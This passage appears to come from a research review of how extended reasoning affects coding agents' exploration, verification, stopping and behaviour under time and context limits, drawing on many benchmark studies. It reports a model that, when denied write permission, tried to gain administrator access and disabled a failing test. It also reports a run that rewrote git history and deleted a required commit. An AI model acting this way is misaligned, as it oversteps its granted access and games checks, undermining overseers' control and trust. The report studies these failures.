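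These agents used their tools early and often to read and search, so a late first edit does not mean that they spent the time thinking. Their habits hardly changed with the size of the required fix. The correlation therefore supports examining the code before editing it, but does not show how much an agent should reason before it starts reading and searching. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that the amount of reading, searching and analysis predicted an agent's accuracy better than the amount of editing.

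Agents can also spend too long reading. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) describes an agent that had to add one method to the plotting library matplotlib. It had found the right files and seen all the relevant code, but it kept rereading for 121 steps and 2.75 million tokens and submitted nothing. In another run, the agent had seen only 57 percent of the relevant code, but it made the edit after a few reads, tested it and solved the task.

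An agent can also open a file and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 trajectories to find the decisive step, where the task began to go wrong. In 35 of them, this step came at or before the first edit. It was a read 81 percent of the time and an edit only 6 percent of the time. Reads made up 75 percent of all steps, so they were only slightly overrepresented among the decisive ones. But the timing suggests that many false premises form when the agent misinterprets real evidence. The method is still rough. When the researchers repeated it on ten trajectories with a larger budget, the decisive step stayed within three steps of the original in only six.

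An agent can also make many tool calls without testing whether its edit works. In a case from *SWE-Trail* (2026), five attempts at an issue in the Rust library schemars all made the same one-line edit, went back to reading code and failed without testing whether the edit was enough. The researchers then collected new attempts, using the record of these failures to choose among actions the agent proposed. The agent proposed a test command, and four of the five new attempts succeeded. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their method, so it shows how an unchecked assumption can make an attempt fail, but not how often this happens.

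If false premises form during exploration, the best time to reason may be after the agent has explored the code and before it changes anything. *PAUSE* (2026) builds a planning step into the harness at that point. It blocks the agent's first request to edit source code, has a planner write a repair plan from the evidence collected so far, and adds the plan to the conversation.

According to Varun's *Before the First Edit?* (2026), PAUSE reports better results overall. Varun checked whether the plans arrived in time. An agent can change a file through the shell, and a rule that watches only the editing tool will miss that change. In one harness, the published data contain a plan for only 260 of 500 runs. Varun concludes that the data cannot show what a plan would have done in any particular run. Shell edits also affect measurements of the first edit in general, since a count based on the editing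 tool can record it too late.

### Which models and tasks fit the picture

Qwen3's thinking models think instead of using tools, but researchers have shown this on problems that the prompt states in full, where it may do little harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro did the same on tasks where it mattered, because nothing in its assignment pointed to where the decisive fact was. At high effort, the other five models in that comparison found more, and may have looked further. For coding agents, the best examples are still single trajectories, including the analysis paralysis case in the 2025 overthinking study.

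Repository tasks probably prevent the worst of this, because an agent fixing a reported bug has to find the faulty code and open the file before it can sensibly edit it. But bug reports seldom mention a function's other callers, or a second place with the same fault. If higher effort does make some coding agents look around less, they should produce more patches that fix the reported case but break behavior that used to work. Benchmarks already record such breakage separately, as failures of pass-to-pass tests, so researchers could check this by comparing those failures across effort levels.

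## How does extra reasoning affect checking, error recovery and stopping?

Extra reasoning is most useful while the agent is working out what went wrong. It is least useful once the fix works, because agents then spend many steps on checks that change nothing, and a few agents break the fix. Much of this late checking also happens with thinking turned off, so long reasoning can't be its only cause.

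In the `parse_duration` example, the agent strips the spaces at the ends of the string, runs the tests and sees the function crash again on "1h 30m". More reasoning can help or hurt at each step from there:

| Step | How more reasoning can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | The agent compares the error with its edit and notices the space in the middle | It explains the crash without reading the whole error message |
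| Form a hypothesis | It considers another cause, such as a second function that splits the string | It works out several fixes for a cause it has not confirmed |
| Gather evidence | It picks a command whose output would rule out one of the causes | It predicts the output instead of running the command |
| Revise | It drops its first explanation when the output contradicts it | It finds a reason to keep the explanation anyway |
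| Confirm | It tests the other formats that the function accepts | It repeats a test that has already passed |
| Stop | It notices a requirement that it has not tested | It keeps changing a fix that works |

Agents can also skip steps: a rogue action goes ahead without the evidence, and premature disengagement leaves out the confirmation.

### Asking an agent to deliberate more

Weinberger and Hozez tested whether users can improve results by asking for more deliberation. Separately from their work on hard bug fixes, they gave agents 24 small coding tasks and varied the wording of the prompt. The plain prompt stated the goal, the files in scope, the acceptance criteria and the test command, and most other versions added one instruction to it. A run counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests.

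The 4,644 valid runs came mainly from six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5. A judge model that did not see the prompt counted the hypotheses, checks and other elements in the reasoning from 2,801 of the open-weight models' runs.

| Instruction | Reasoning tokens compared with the plain prompt | Typical change in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Compare several approaches, then implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times | 3.5 more approaches, about three of them developed and then dropped |
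| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | No more hypotheses, evidence or checks |
| Be absolutely certain of the result | 1.3 to 1.9 times | One more check of a settled fact |
| Start in the test files (a false hint) | 2.6 times | One more unsupported assumption |

A prompt that only repeated the requirements barely changed the amount of reasoning, so the effect comes from what the prompt asks for, not its length.

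Asking for several approaches did not raise the success rate, which was 95.2 percent compared with 96.5 percent for the plain prompt. Among matched groups of runs with different results, the plain prompt did better in 26 and the longer deliberation in 13 (p = 0.053). The agents made no more code edits than with the plain prompt, so the additional approaches existed mostly in their reasoning. No discarded approach in the annotated runs contained a solution that a plain-prompt run had looked for and missed.

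On combinations of task and model that were already easy, success fell from 98.8 to 96.4 percent, and edits outside the permitted files became about three times as common (2.5 times in the paper's appendix). Part of the fall in success may be an artifact of selection, because Weinberger and Hozez classed a combination as easy if the plain prompt had a high success rate on it, which favors combinations where that prompt succeeded partly by luck. On hard combinations, an apparent gain of 4.8 percentage points shrank to 0.4 points on new runs, and they found that the same kind of selection explained most of the original gain.

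Deliberation could do little to help on these tasks, because agents solved almost all of them with the plain prompt and hardly any required a choice between designs. Comparing approaches might help on a larger task where the obvious fix is subtly wrong.

The deep-thinking instruction roughly doubled the length of the reasoning and made it more repetitive, but the number of tool calls did not change significantly. This shows that a model can reason at greater length without gaining more information. The judge could only count what appeared in the text, so it may have missed some useful computation, but any such computation did not improve the models' success rate.

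Of the features the judge counted, only unsupported assumptions were associated with failure (correlation −0.19). The association is weak and may partly reflect struggling agents guessing more. But it agrees with an earlier study, cited in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), that traced most failures of command-line agents to epistemic errors such as acting on a false premise. The false hint about the test files also led agents to make more assumptions and deliberate about four times as much before their first edit.

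*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between ways of continuing a long task. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6-luna's by +2.2. Both models reasoned longest on the type of question they answered worst. The paper's explanation is that the deciding evidence appears only in later work, so an agent would have to start on one option to find out whether it was right.

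### Recovering when the tools change

More reasoning made a large difference in *ScrambleToolBench*, where agents have to recover from changes in their environment. The benchmark gives an agent 28 tools with random names and no descriptions. The agent has to call each tool to find out what it does, and solve five tasks in a row with at most 100 actions for each. In the harder condition, seven of the names move to different tools between tasks, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

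In this condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 2 of 20 episodes at low reasoning and 18 of 20 at high reasoning, far too large a difference to be chance. In all 18 failed episodes at low reasoning, the model quit before it reached the action limit. More reasoning therefore seems to have kept it from quitting early. Claude Sonnet 5, which also did better with more reasoning, never quit early.

Neither model found an efficient way to recover, although one exists. After each wrong result, the agent can call the tool name that used to produce that result. Suppose that tool A reads files, B lists users and C checks the network. After the change, the agent calls A to read a file and gets a network check. C used to check the network, so the agent calls C next and gets the list of users. B used to list users, so the agent calls B, which now reads files.

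With seven names in the cycle, this method takes at most six additional calls. Each task needs four tools, so the expected number is

(1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25

The expression in parentheses is the chance that at least one of the four tools has moved, with C(n,k) counting combinations as before.

Claude Sonnet 5 needed 7.5 times as many additional actions at high reasoning and 8.9 times as many at low reasoning. Its search became less wasteful with more reasoning. Calls to tools it had already explored fell from an average of 164 to 132, which conflicts with the abstract's claim that more reasoning "only amplifies" brute-force search. However, more reasoning did not lead the model to the shortcut. It called the next name in the chain on 14.1 percent of opportunities at high reasoning and 14.0 percent at low, only slightly more often than a random choice would (10.6 percent).

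Real tools have meaningful names, so this test is deliberately extreme. A coding agent faces a milder version of the problem when a library has changed since the model was trained and a familiar function no longer works as expected.

### Recovering from its own mistakes

An agent's mistakes stay in its prompt, where they can influence later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting wrong answers in a model's history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the task as looking up values in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. Models that did not think made more new errors after seeing their own past errors, and larger models were no less affected. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

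This result counts against the idea that a reasoning stage makes models more vulnerable to their own errors. But the model has all the values it needs at every turn, whereas a coding agent that has misdiagnosed a bug may need to open another file to notice the mistake.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents corrected some serious errors and went on to complete the task.

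In Weinberger and Hozez's effort experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 fixed six hard bugs at extra high effort that it had failed to fix at low effort. Three of the six gains recurred when the researchers repeated the runs. In all three cases, the low-effort agent had made an incomplete change to code that spans several modules. More effort may prevent this mistake because an agent that reconsiders its fix can search the repository to check whether other places need the same change.

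Reconsidering a problem is useful when it leads to an action that could prove the current explanation wrong. In one *ScrambleToolBench* example, Qwen3.6-27B took no such action. It was looking for an archive file with a search tool that had stopped working because the tool's name had moved. When the search returned nothing, the model reasoned that the file name might have a numeric suffix and called the same tool again. It repeated this for several steps, with a slightly different reason each time. Calling any other tool would have been more informative, because the result could have revealed that the names had moved.

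### Checking at high effort

Agents check their work more often at high effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps that all eight models took on 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 tasks from the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. They counted three kinds of verification: planning a check, running it, and confirming that the result matches what the agent expected.

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification acts at its lowest reasoning level and 12.3 at its highest on tasks it passed at both levels. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models verified more at the higher level in both groups of tasks.

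Most of Sonnet 5's additional checking was therefore on tasks it could already solve. It added only about one check on the tasks it failed, where a good check might have exposed the error. An agent without a working solution may have less to check.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the additional checking does not necessarily change the result. But the two groups exclude every task whose outcome changed between effort levels. If a check at high effort turned a failure into a success, the task would be in neither group, so we cannot tell from these counts how often checking helps.

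An agent can check its work and still fail. For example, the Terminal-Bench task `dna-insert` requires a solution that meets a numerical constraint. At its highest effort level, GPT-5.6-sol reported that its output met the constraint, but the benchmark's tests rejected it. The low-effort run passed.

GLM-5.2 passed the `sanitize-git-repo` task at its lower effort setting but failed it at maximum effort, even though it verified more. In the maximum-effort run, it rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit that the benchmark required it to preserve. Its checks evidently did not cover this damage. Each setting ran only once, so the reversal may be chance.

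An agent that misunderstands a task can write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Suppose the agent fixing `parse_duration` wrongly believes that the function should return minutes. It changes the function so that "1h 30m" gives 90 and writes a test that expects 90. The test passes, and running it again doesn't reveal the mistake. Existing tests or the function's documentation would be better evidence, because they don't depend on the agent's reading of the issue.

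Repeating a check without changing the code adds little unless the test is unreliable. In Weinberger and Hozez's prompt experiments, telling agents to be absolutely certain added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the visible tests had passed, but did not raise the success rate. In the most extreme case, Kimi K2.6 ran a passing test suite six more times. Runs with the most redundant verification made a median of 15 tool calls, compared with 6 for runs with none, and did not succeed more often.

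The harness also affects how much an agent tests. Test runs made up 52 percent of tool calls in Claude Code and 22 percent in Pi, a smaller harness, although agents solved these small tasks at similar rates in both.

### Carrying on after the fix works

The agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, so it has to judge when it is done. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long agents continue after solving the task. They saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version.

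In successful runs by Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the median share of steps taken after the first correct patch ranged from 35 to 60 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. Across all the settings analyzed in detail, agents spent 48 to 63 percent of these late steps on verification and another 15 to 29 percent on exploring the repository.

None of this work was needed, but the agent had no confirmation that its patch was correct. The next table compares the risks of stopping too early and too late. Both columns give shares of the runs that produced a correct patch at some point.

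| Model and benchmark | First edit not yet correct | Correct patch later broken and not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 34% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 30% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, SWE-Bench Pro | 62% | 4% |

Some work after the first edit is clearly worthwhile, even though it occasionally ruins a good fix. An agent that always stopped after its first edit would fail the runs in the middle column, which far outnumber those in the last column.

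Agents can keep working after their tests pass even without a reasoning stage. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied eight open-weight models with thinking turned off wherever the model allowed it. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In 80 to 87 percent of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. Some of this extra work is encouraged by the harness's prompt, which includes an instruction to test edge cases before finishing.

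Yang and colleagues also worked out when stopping earlier would cost successes. If a rule ends some runs early, the success rate changes by

ΔQ = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule ends early, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed its patch had it continued. The last factor, δ, is the share of these changes that would have repaired a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a correct one.

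They applied this to a rule that stops once the same patch has passed the agent's tests twice. With Qwen3.6-27B, δ was similar in SWE-agent (0.08) and mini-SWE-agent (0.07), but the agent would have changed its patch in 40 percent of the stopped runs in SWE-agent and only 10 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early therefore lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, meaning later changes broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 points.

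Agents often misjudge when to stop. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B the option to submit after its first passing test, it did so in only 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases. In 61 to 72 percent of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests, while in the rest it was right to continue. But telling an agent to stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass can also make it fail. Weinberger and Hozez gave Claude Sonnet 5 this instruction on an ambiguous task, and it failed three of five runs because it never opened the file with the requirements.

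Agents also kept working in Chen and colleagues' repair tasks, in which the fix was blocked. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in the sqlparse library but had no permission to change the source folder. By its fifth step, it had tried to edit the code and been refused, checked who owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. It then tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and continued until it had used all 80 of its allowed steps.

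Across the benchmark, agents took an average of 7.5 steps to gather enough evidence that something was blocking them. When Chen and colleagues gave them a tool for requesting human help and told them that they could leave a task unfinished, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, although Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. Most of the other agents evidently could stop without a better diagnosis once they had an acceptable way to do so.

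## What happens when long reasoning meets limits on time and context?

Long reasoning can make an agent fail because it runs out of time or space before it finishes. Raising the limit lets some of these runs succeed, but others would probably still fail. Old reasoning that stays in the prompt might also make later decisions worse, even when the agent has plenty of room left. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, since it comes from a few Qwen models, and experiments on Kimi K3 suggest that keeping old reasoning does little harm.

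### How thinking uses up steps

If every step consists of some thinking and one tool call, an agent with a time limit T can take roughly

N ≈ T / (t_think + t_tool)

steps, where t_think and t_tool are the average times per step. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes, a tool call takes 9 seconds and the model writes 50 tokens per second. With 300 tokens of reasoning per step, a step takes 15 seconds and the agent gets 60 steps. With 1,800 tokens, a step takes 45 seconds and the agent gets 20. A task that needs 30 steps is now out of reach, unless the longer reasoning leads to better decisions that cut the number of steps by a third.

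The loss is much smaller when the tools are slow. If each step includes a two-minute build, the agent has time for seven steps with short reasoning or five with long reasoning.

An agent can also save long reasoning for the steps where it matters most. In the first example, suppose it reasons at length for only three planning steps and three final checking steps. Those six steps take 270 seconds, which leaves time for 42 short ones. That makes 48 steps in total, more than twice as many as with long reasoning throughout.

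LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tried a schedule of this kind with GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model has four effort levels, of which extra high is the highest. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports a success rate of 53.9 percent with extra high effort throughout and 63.6 percent with high effort throughout. The final version of the agent used extra high effort for planning and verification and high effort for writing the code, and it reached 66.5 percent.

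Trivedy attributes the low score at extra high effort to timeouts and notes that more reasoning can more than double the time and tokens an agent uses, but does not report how many timeouts occurred. The gap between high and extra high effort is about nine tasks. That is roughly twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single runs on 89 tasks, so the gap is probably not just chance.

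The case for the mixed schedule is much weaker. Its 2.9-point lead over high effort could easily be due to chance, and Trivedy says that different ways of dividing the effort made little difference in trial runs. LangChain also improved the harness during the project by adding instructions to test the code, a reminder to verify before finishing and warnings about the remaining time. The post does not say whether the three scores come from the same version of the harness.

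An agent that times out might also have failed with more time. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode twice on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 96 minutes, and 12 attempts ran out of time. When they raised the limit to ten hours, none did, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 of 89. Most of the attempts that timed out would probably have failed anyway. However, 96 minutes is generous, and a tighter limit would also stop agents that are making good progress.

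Trivedy points out that everyday coding rarely has a strict time limit. A developer who can wait may therefore get more from extra high effort than the Terminal-Bench score suggests.

### Responses that stop in mid-thought

Many harnesses also limit the length of a single response. The model writes its reasoning before its tool call, so if the reasoning reaches this limit, the response ends without a call and the harness has nothing to run.

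Liu and Han saw this with Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 easier tasks of SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode and Claude Code both had a cap of about 32,000 tokens. When a response hit the cap, OpenCode ended the attempt, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

| | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a cut-off response | 38 | 52 |
| Attempts that ended on one | 34 | 1 |
| Success rate of attempts with a cut-off response | 7.9% | 69% |
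| Success rate of all other attempts | 75.9% | 79% |

Of the 34 attempts that ended this way in OpenCode, 33 failed, and 32 made no changes to the repository. The model had typically taken only about 11 steps. In Claude Code, the same model's reasoning exceeded the cap more often, but it still solved most of those tasks, so the long reasoning did not by itself make an attempt fail.

OpenCode's success rate on these tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than Claude Code's and mini-SWE-agent's. When Liu and Han excluded tasks where either harness being compared had hit a limit or had its run fail because of a technical fault, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points. The output cap may therefore explain about half of the original gap.

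Two attempted fixes raised success rates, but neither result was conclusive. On 73 tasks where a response had been cut off, raising the cap to 131,000 tokens increased successes from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). Liu and Han also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make the model continue. They tested it on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed because the last response was cut off or the agent had changed nothing. The success rate was 63.4 percent with the prompt and 58.5 percent without it (p = 0.29).

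OpenCode solved more than half of these tasks on a plain rerun, so whether the model gets stuck in a 32,000-token thought varies a lot between attempts. A user who notices an empty submission has a good chance of fixing it by trying again.

### Running out of context

An agent can also fill its context window. Most production harnesses shorten the conversation before this happens, but mini-SWE-agent does not. In Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts at the hardest tasks overflowed the 131,000-token window, while Claude Code and OpenCode each lost at most one attempt that way.

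Many of the 11 tasks that overflowed seem too hard for the model in any harness, since the other two harnesses together solved only three of them. The overflows therefore prevented fewer than 11 successes. Seven of the tasks overflowed again on a rerun, so overflow seems to depend mainly on the task.

Reasoning sometimes takes up only a small part of the context window. Claude Code appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt. Liu and Han estimated that with GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning accounted for 82 of the 937 tokens that each step added to the prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accounted for 187 of 1,308. The rest was mainly tool results, tool calls and visible text, which an agent also produces when it thinks very little.

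In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) found that context exhaustion was similarly concentrated in one model. Their agents analyze data instead of working in repositories. They query the database of a simulated food delivery company, write Python and then file decisions such as forecasts or account bans. Of 9,869 runs, 65 exhausted the context window. All 65 used Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models, and they made up about one in ten of its runs.

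Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 21.1 points out of 100 at low effort, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high, while most of the other models kept improving as effort rose. Tomitsuka and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning fills Qwen's shorter context window sooner. This is plausible, since about 15 more runs scoring zero at high effort than at medium would be enough to cause the drop. But the drop is within the confidence intervals, and Tomitsuka and colleagues do not treat it as an effect of effort.

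### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

Even when the context window has room, a harness must keep or discard the reasoning from earlier steps. If it keeps everything, the prompt fills with abandoned ideas and repeated plans, and models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. If it discards everything, the model sees what it did but not why. In the `parse_duration` example, the agent would see that it had searched for the function and edited one line, but would have to work out again what it had concluded about the space.

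In *SWE-AGILE*, Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared both options with Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified and then tested a compromise. At each step, the trained model writes its reasoning, then a digest of one or two sentences, and then its action. The prompt includes every earlier action and tool result, but it includes the full reasoning only for the last two to five steps and the digests for all earlier ones.

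Replacing older reasoning with short digests saves a lot of space in a long trajectory. At each step, the final version of the model wrote about 820 tokens of reasoning and a digest of about 27 tokens. By step 40, keeping all earlier reasoning would take about 32,000 tokens. Keeping the reasoning from the last three steps in full, plus a digest of every step, takes about 3,500.

| Qwen3-8B setup | Success rate | Average steps |
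|---|---|---|
| No extra training, all reasoning kept | 12.42% | 26.1 |
| No extra training, only the current step's reasoning | 15.83% | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary trajectories | 14.83% | 23.9 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 16.03% | 18.9 |
| Fine-tuned to write digests | 21.45% | 21.0 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 24.05% | 24.6 |

The first two rows are directly comparable, and they show that keeping all the reasoning lowered the success rate by 3.4 points. Each figure is the average of two runs. If these runs vary as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, the difference is a little over two standard deviations, so it is probably real.

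Lian and colleagues attribute this to the model losing track of information in a long prompt. They add that Qwen3's training may be partly responsible, and a model that rarely saw its own old reasoning during training could well handle it badly. The agent's context window of 65,536 tokens may also have contributed. When its earlier reasoning was not kept, the model wrote about 1,075 tokens of reasoning per step. At that rate, keeping the reasoning from 26 steps would take up about 28,000 tokens, before counting code or test output. Some runs may therefore have failed because the window was full, and the comparison doesn't separate these from runs in which the model made worse decisions.

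The much larger gain in the last two rows does not come from the digests alone. To create training examples, Lian and colleagues took about 2,200 successful trajectories with only brief comments. At each step, they showed a much larger Qwen3 model the next action and had it write detailed reasoning that led to that action, along with a digest. The small model therefore learned from better reasoning as well as from a new way of storing it. The study has no run that trains on the same detailed reasoning while keeping all of it in the prompt, which would have separated the two effects.

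The digests shortened the reasoning, and the final model wrote about a quarter less per step than the untrained model that saw only its current reasoning. Lian and colleagues think the untrained model wrote more because it kept working out the state of the task from scratch. Thinking was still essential, because the untrained model solved hardly any tasks with thinking off.

### Do models lose sight of the requirements?

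Reasoning can also make a model less likely to follow its instructions within a single response. In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) had models build websites from text, screenshots or videos. A judging agent then opened each site in a real browser and scored how well it met the specification.

The 235-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Qwen3-VL family scored 35.0 out of 100 on this measure, while its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 42.1. The reasoning model's sites started and ran slightly better, but they left out required features significantly more often. Lei and colleagues attribute the omissions to "attention dilution", meaning that the long reasoning pushes the specification far from where the model writes the code, so the model overlooks some requirements. They point out that the smaller 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes less reasoning, scored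 almost the same as its instruction-tuned counterpart (20.9 and 20.8).

This is a hypothesis, because Lei and colleagues did not vary the length of the reasoning or the position of the specification. Differences in training between the two versions could also have caused the omissions. The two smaller models implemented so little of the specifications that an additional loss would be hard to see. One could test the hypothesis by repeating the specification after the reasoning, just before the model starts coding. If distance is the problem, the model should then implement many of the missing features.

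### What happens when old reasoning disappears

If clutter in the prompt distracts a model, removing it should help. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* tested this with Kimi K3. After Kimi K3 wrote its reasoning at each step, a judge model marked passages that repeated known information or were padding. The software deleted those passages, and Kimi K3 wrote its reply and tool call from what was left. Later prompts included only the shortened version of the reasoning.

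This removed 41 percent of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified, and the success rate went from 89.0 to 89.5 percent. On MCP-Atlas, it removed 46 percent, and the rate went from 65.0 to 62.3 percent. Kimi K3 evidently didn't need most of this text to choose its actions. But the text wasn't lowering the success rate much either, since removing it brought no clear improvement. The model also had to write every passage before the judge could delete it, so the method saves space in the context window without reducing thinking time.

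When the researchers deleted all of Kimi K3's reasoning, they also deleted what the model had just worked out for its next action, so we can infer little about old reasoning from the much larger loss that followed.

Another experiment in the same study did isolate the effect of the earlier reasoning. The researchers stopped trajectories at selected turns and had Kimi K3 generate the next turn 16 times from the original prompt and 16 times from a prompt with some or all of the earlier reasoning removed. In both cases, the model could still reason before acting. The researchers then tested whether the two sets of actions differed by more than chance.

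| Deleted from earlier turns | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Only the passages marked as waste | 3.0% of turns changed | 10.5% |
| All reasoning | 25.0% | 37.9% |

The test used a significance threshold of 0.05, so about 5 percent of turns would appear to change even if the deletion had no effect. The 3.0 percent for marked waste on SWE-bench Verified is below that. Pooling all the turns revealed an effect, but it was tiny compared with the normal variation between attempts.

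The 25.0 percent is far above chance, so Kimi K3 uses some of its old reasoning. At the other turns, the earlier actions and tool results probably contained enough information, although 16 samples per prompt are too few to rule out small changes. A different action isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers did not measure how the success rate changes when an agent loses only its old reasoning.

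The judge sometimes marked passages that the agent needed. When the researchers deleted the marked passages after the first turn on MCP-Atlas and let the agent continue, its success rate fell from 75.3 to 65.6 percent. The agent failed nine tasks it had previously solved and solved no new ones, a result that would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Deleting marked passages a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through SWE-bench trajectories did not change the success rate. Some apparent repetition at the start of a task may be the agent settling on a plan.

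Several model makers now favor keeping the reasoning. Lian and colleagues cite the 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, which found that discarding reasoning when a new message arrives forces the model to think through the whole problem again at each later tool call. They also cite MiniMax, which says agents using its M2 model need the full session history, including the reasoning. OpenAI also made keeping the reasoning the default with GPT-5.6.

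The result for Qwen3-8B does not contradict this advice. MiniMax M2 has a context window of 204,800 tokens, more than three times what Qwen3-8B had in the experiment, and its makers intend users to keep its earlier reasoning in context. Developers who run a small open model with a short context window should compare both settings on their own tasks, because the one that suits MiniMax M2 may not suit their model.

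## Why do some instruction-tuned models beat their reasoning versions?

Some developers build both an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version from the same base model. The reasoning version does much better on programming puzzles, but in several pairs the instruction-tuned version does better as a coding agent. The most likely causes are that the reasoning version was trained less on using tools or that the test setup was a poor fit for it. Neither is proven, because the published pairs differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.

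### Six matched pairs

The next table gives success rates in percent, with the instruction-tuned version before the arrow and the reasoning version after it. The first five rows come from *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The last row compares a model for chip design and other industrial programming, from *InCoder-32B* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with its reasoning version, from *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

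| Pair | Terminal-Bench 1 | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 15.0 → 8.8 | 13.5 → 3.4 | 45.2 → 44.6 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 44.5 → 47.1 | 27.8 → 33.7 | 69.2 → 71.3 |
| IQuest-Coder 7B (2026) | 22.5 → 21.3 | 11.2 → 6.9 | 45.0 → 38.8 |
| IQuest-Coder 14B (2026) | 36.3 → 26.3 | 16.9 → 14.1 | 66.2 → 63.6 |
| IQuest-Coder 40B (2026) | 52.5 → 30.0 | 33.0 → 22.3 | 70.4 → 71.2 |
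| InCoder-32B (2026) | 35.0 → 38.8 | 22.5 → 21.6 | 74.8 → 70.4 |

The reasoning version scored lower in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Kimi K2, the largest model here, is the only one whose reasoning version scored higher every time.

Two of the reasoning versions' losses on Terminal-Bench are unlikely to be due to chance. On the benchmark's second version, the scores correspond to 12 of 89 tasks solved by the instruction-tuned Qwen3 and 3 by the reasoning one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of at most 0.035, the value if the two models solved no tasks in common. On the first version, the scores of the 40-billion-parameter IQuest-Coder correspond to 42 and 24 of 80 tasks, for a p-value of about 0.04 at most.

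The gaps are smaller on SWE-bench Verified. Two runs of the same agent typically differ by about 2 points on this benchmark, so only the losses of the smallest IQuest-Coder (6.2 points) and InCoder-32B (4.4 points) are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

The table leaves out the IQuest-Coder Loop variant, which passes its input through the same layers twice. Its reasoning and instruction-tuned versions have identical published scores on SWE-bench Verified and two tool-use benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. On the original Terminal-Bench, the reasoning version scored 30.0 percent and the instruction-tuned version scored 51.3 percent.

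On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems that a model answers without a repository, the reasoning version beat the instruction-tuned version in all of the same six pairs, by 12 to 31 points on the benchmark's sixth release. The reasoning version of the 40-billion-parameter IQuest-Coder scored 30.8 points higher there but 22.5 points lower on the first Terminal-Bench. A general inability to write code therefore doesn't explain why these reasoning models do worse as agents.

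### How far to trust the table

The same research group leads all three papers and reuses the same scores for Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so the papers are not independent evidence. The IQuest report does not name the harness or give the output limits for each version, which matters because a reasoning version needs more output tokens before its first tool call.

The setup may not have suited the reasoning version of Qwen3, judging by some of the model's other scores in that report. In CRUXEval, a model reads a short Python function and must give an input that would produce a given output. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 got 62.0 percent and the reasoning version 15.2 percent, far below the 66.9 percent of a much older model with 7 billion parameters. The reasoning version solves 74 percent of competition problems, so its low CRUXEval score is more likely due to cut-off responses or answers in an unexpected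 format than to a lack of ability. Either problem could also have lowered its score on Terminal-Bench.

The InCoder paper attributes similar drops to benchmarks that favor concise answers. On BIRD, where models turn questions into database queries, the reasoning version scored lower in all six pairs. Kimi K2's reasoning version scored 40.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the instruction-tuned version, although the reasoning version was the better agent.

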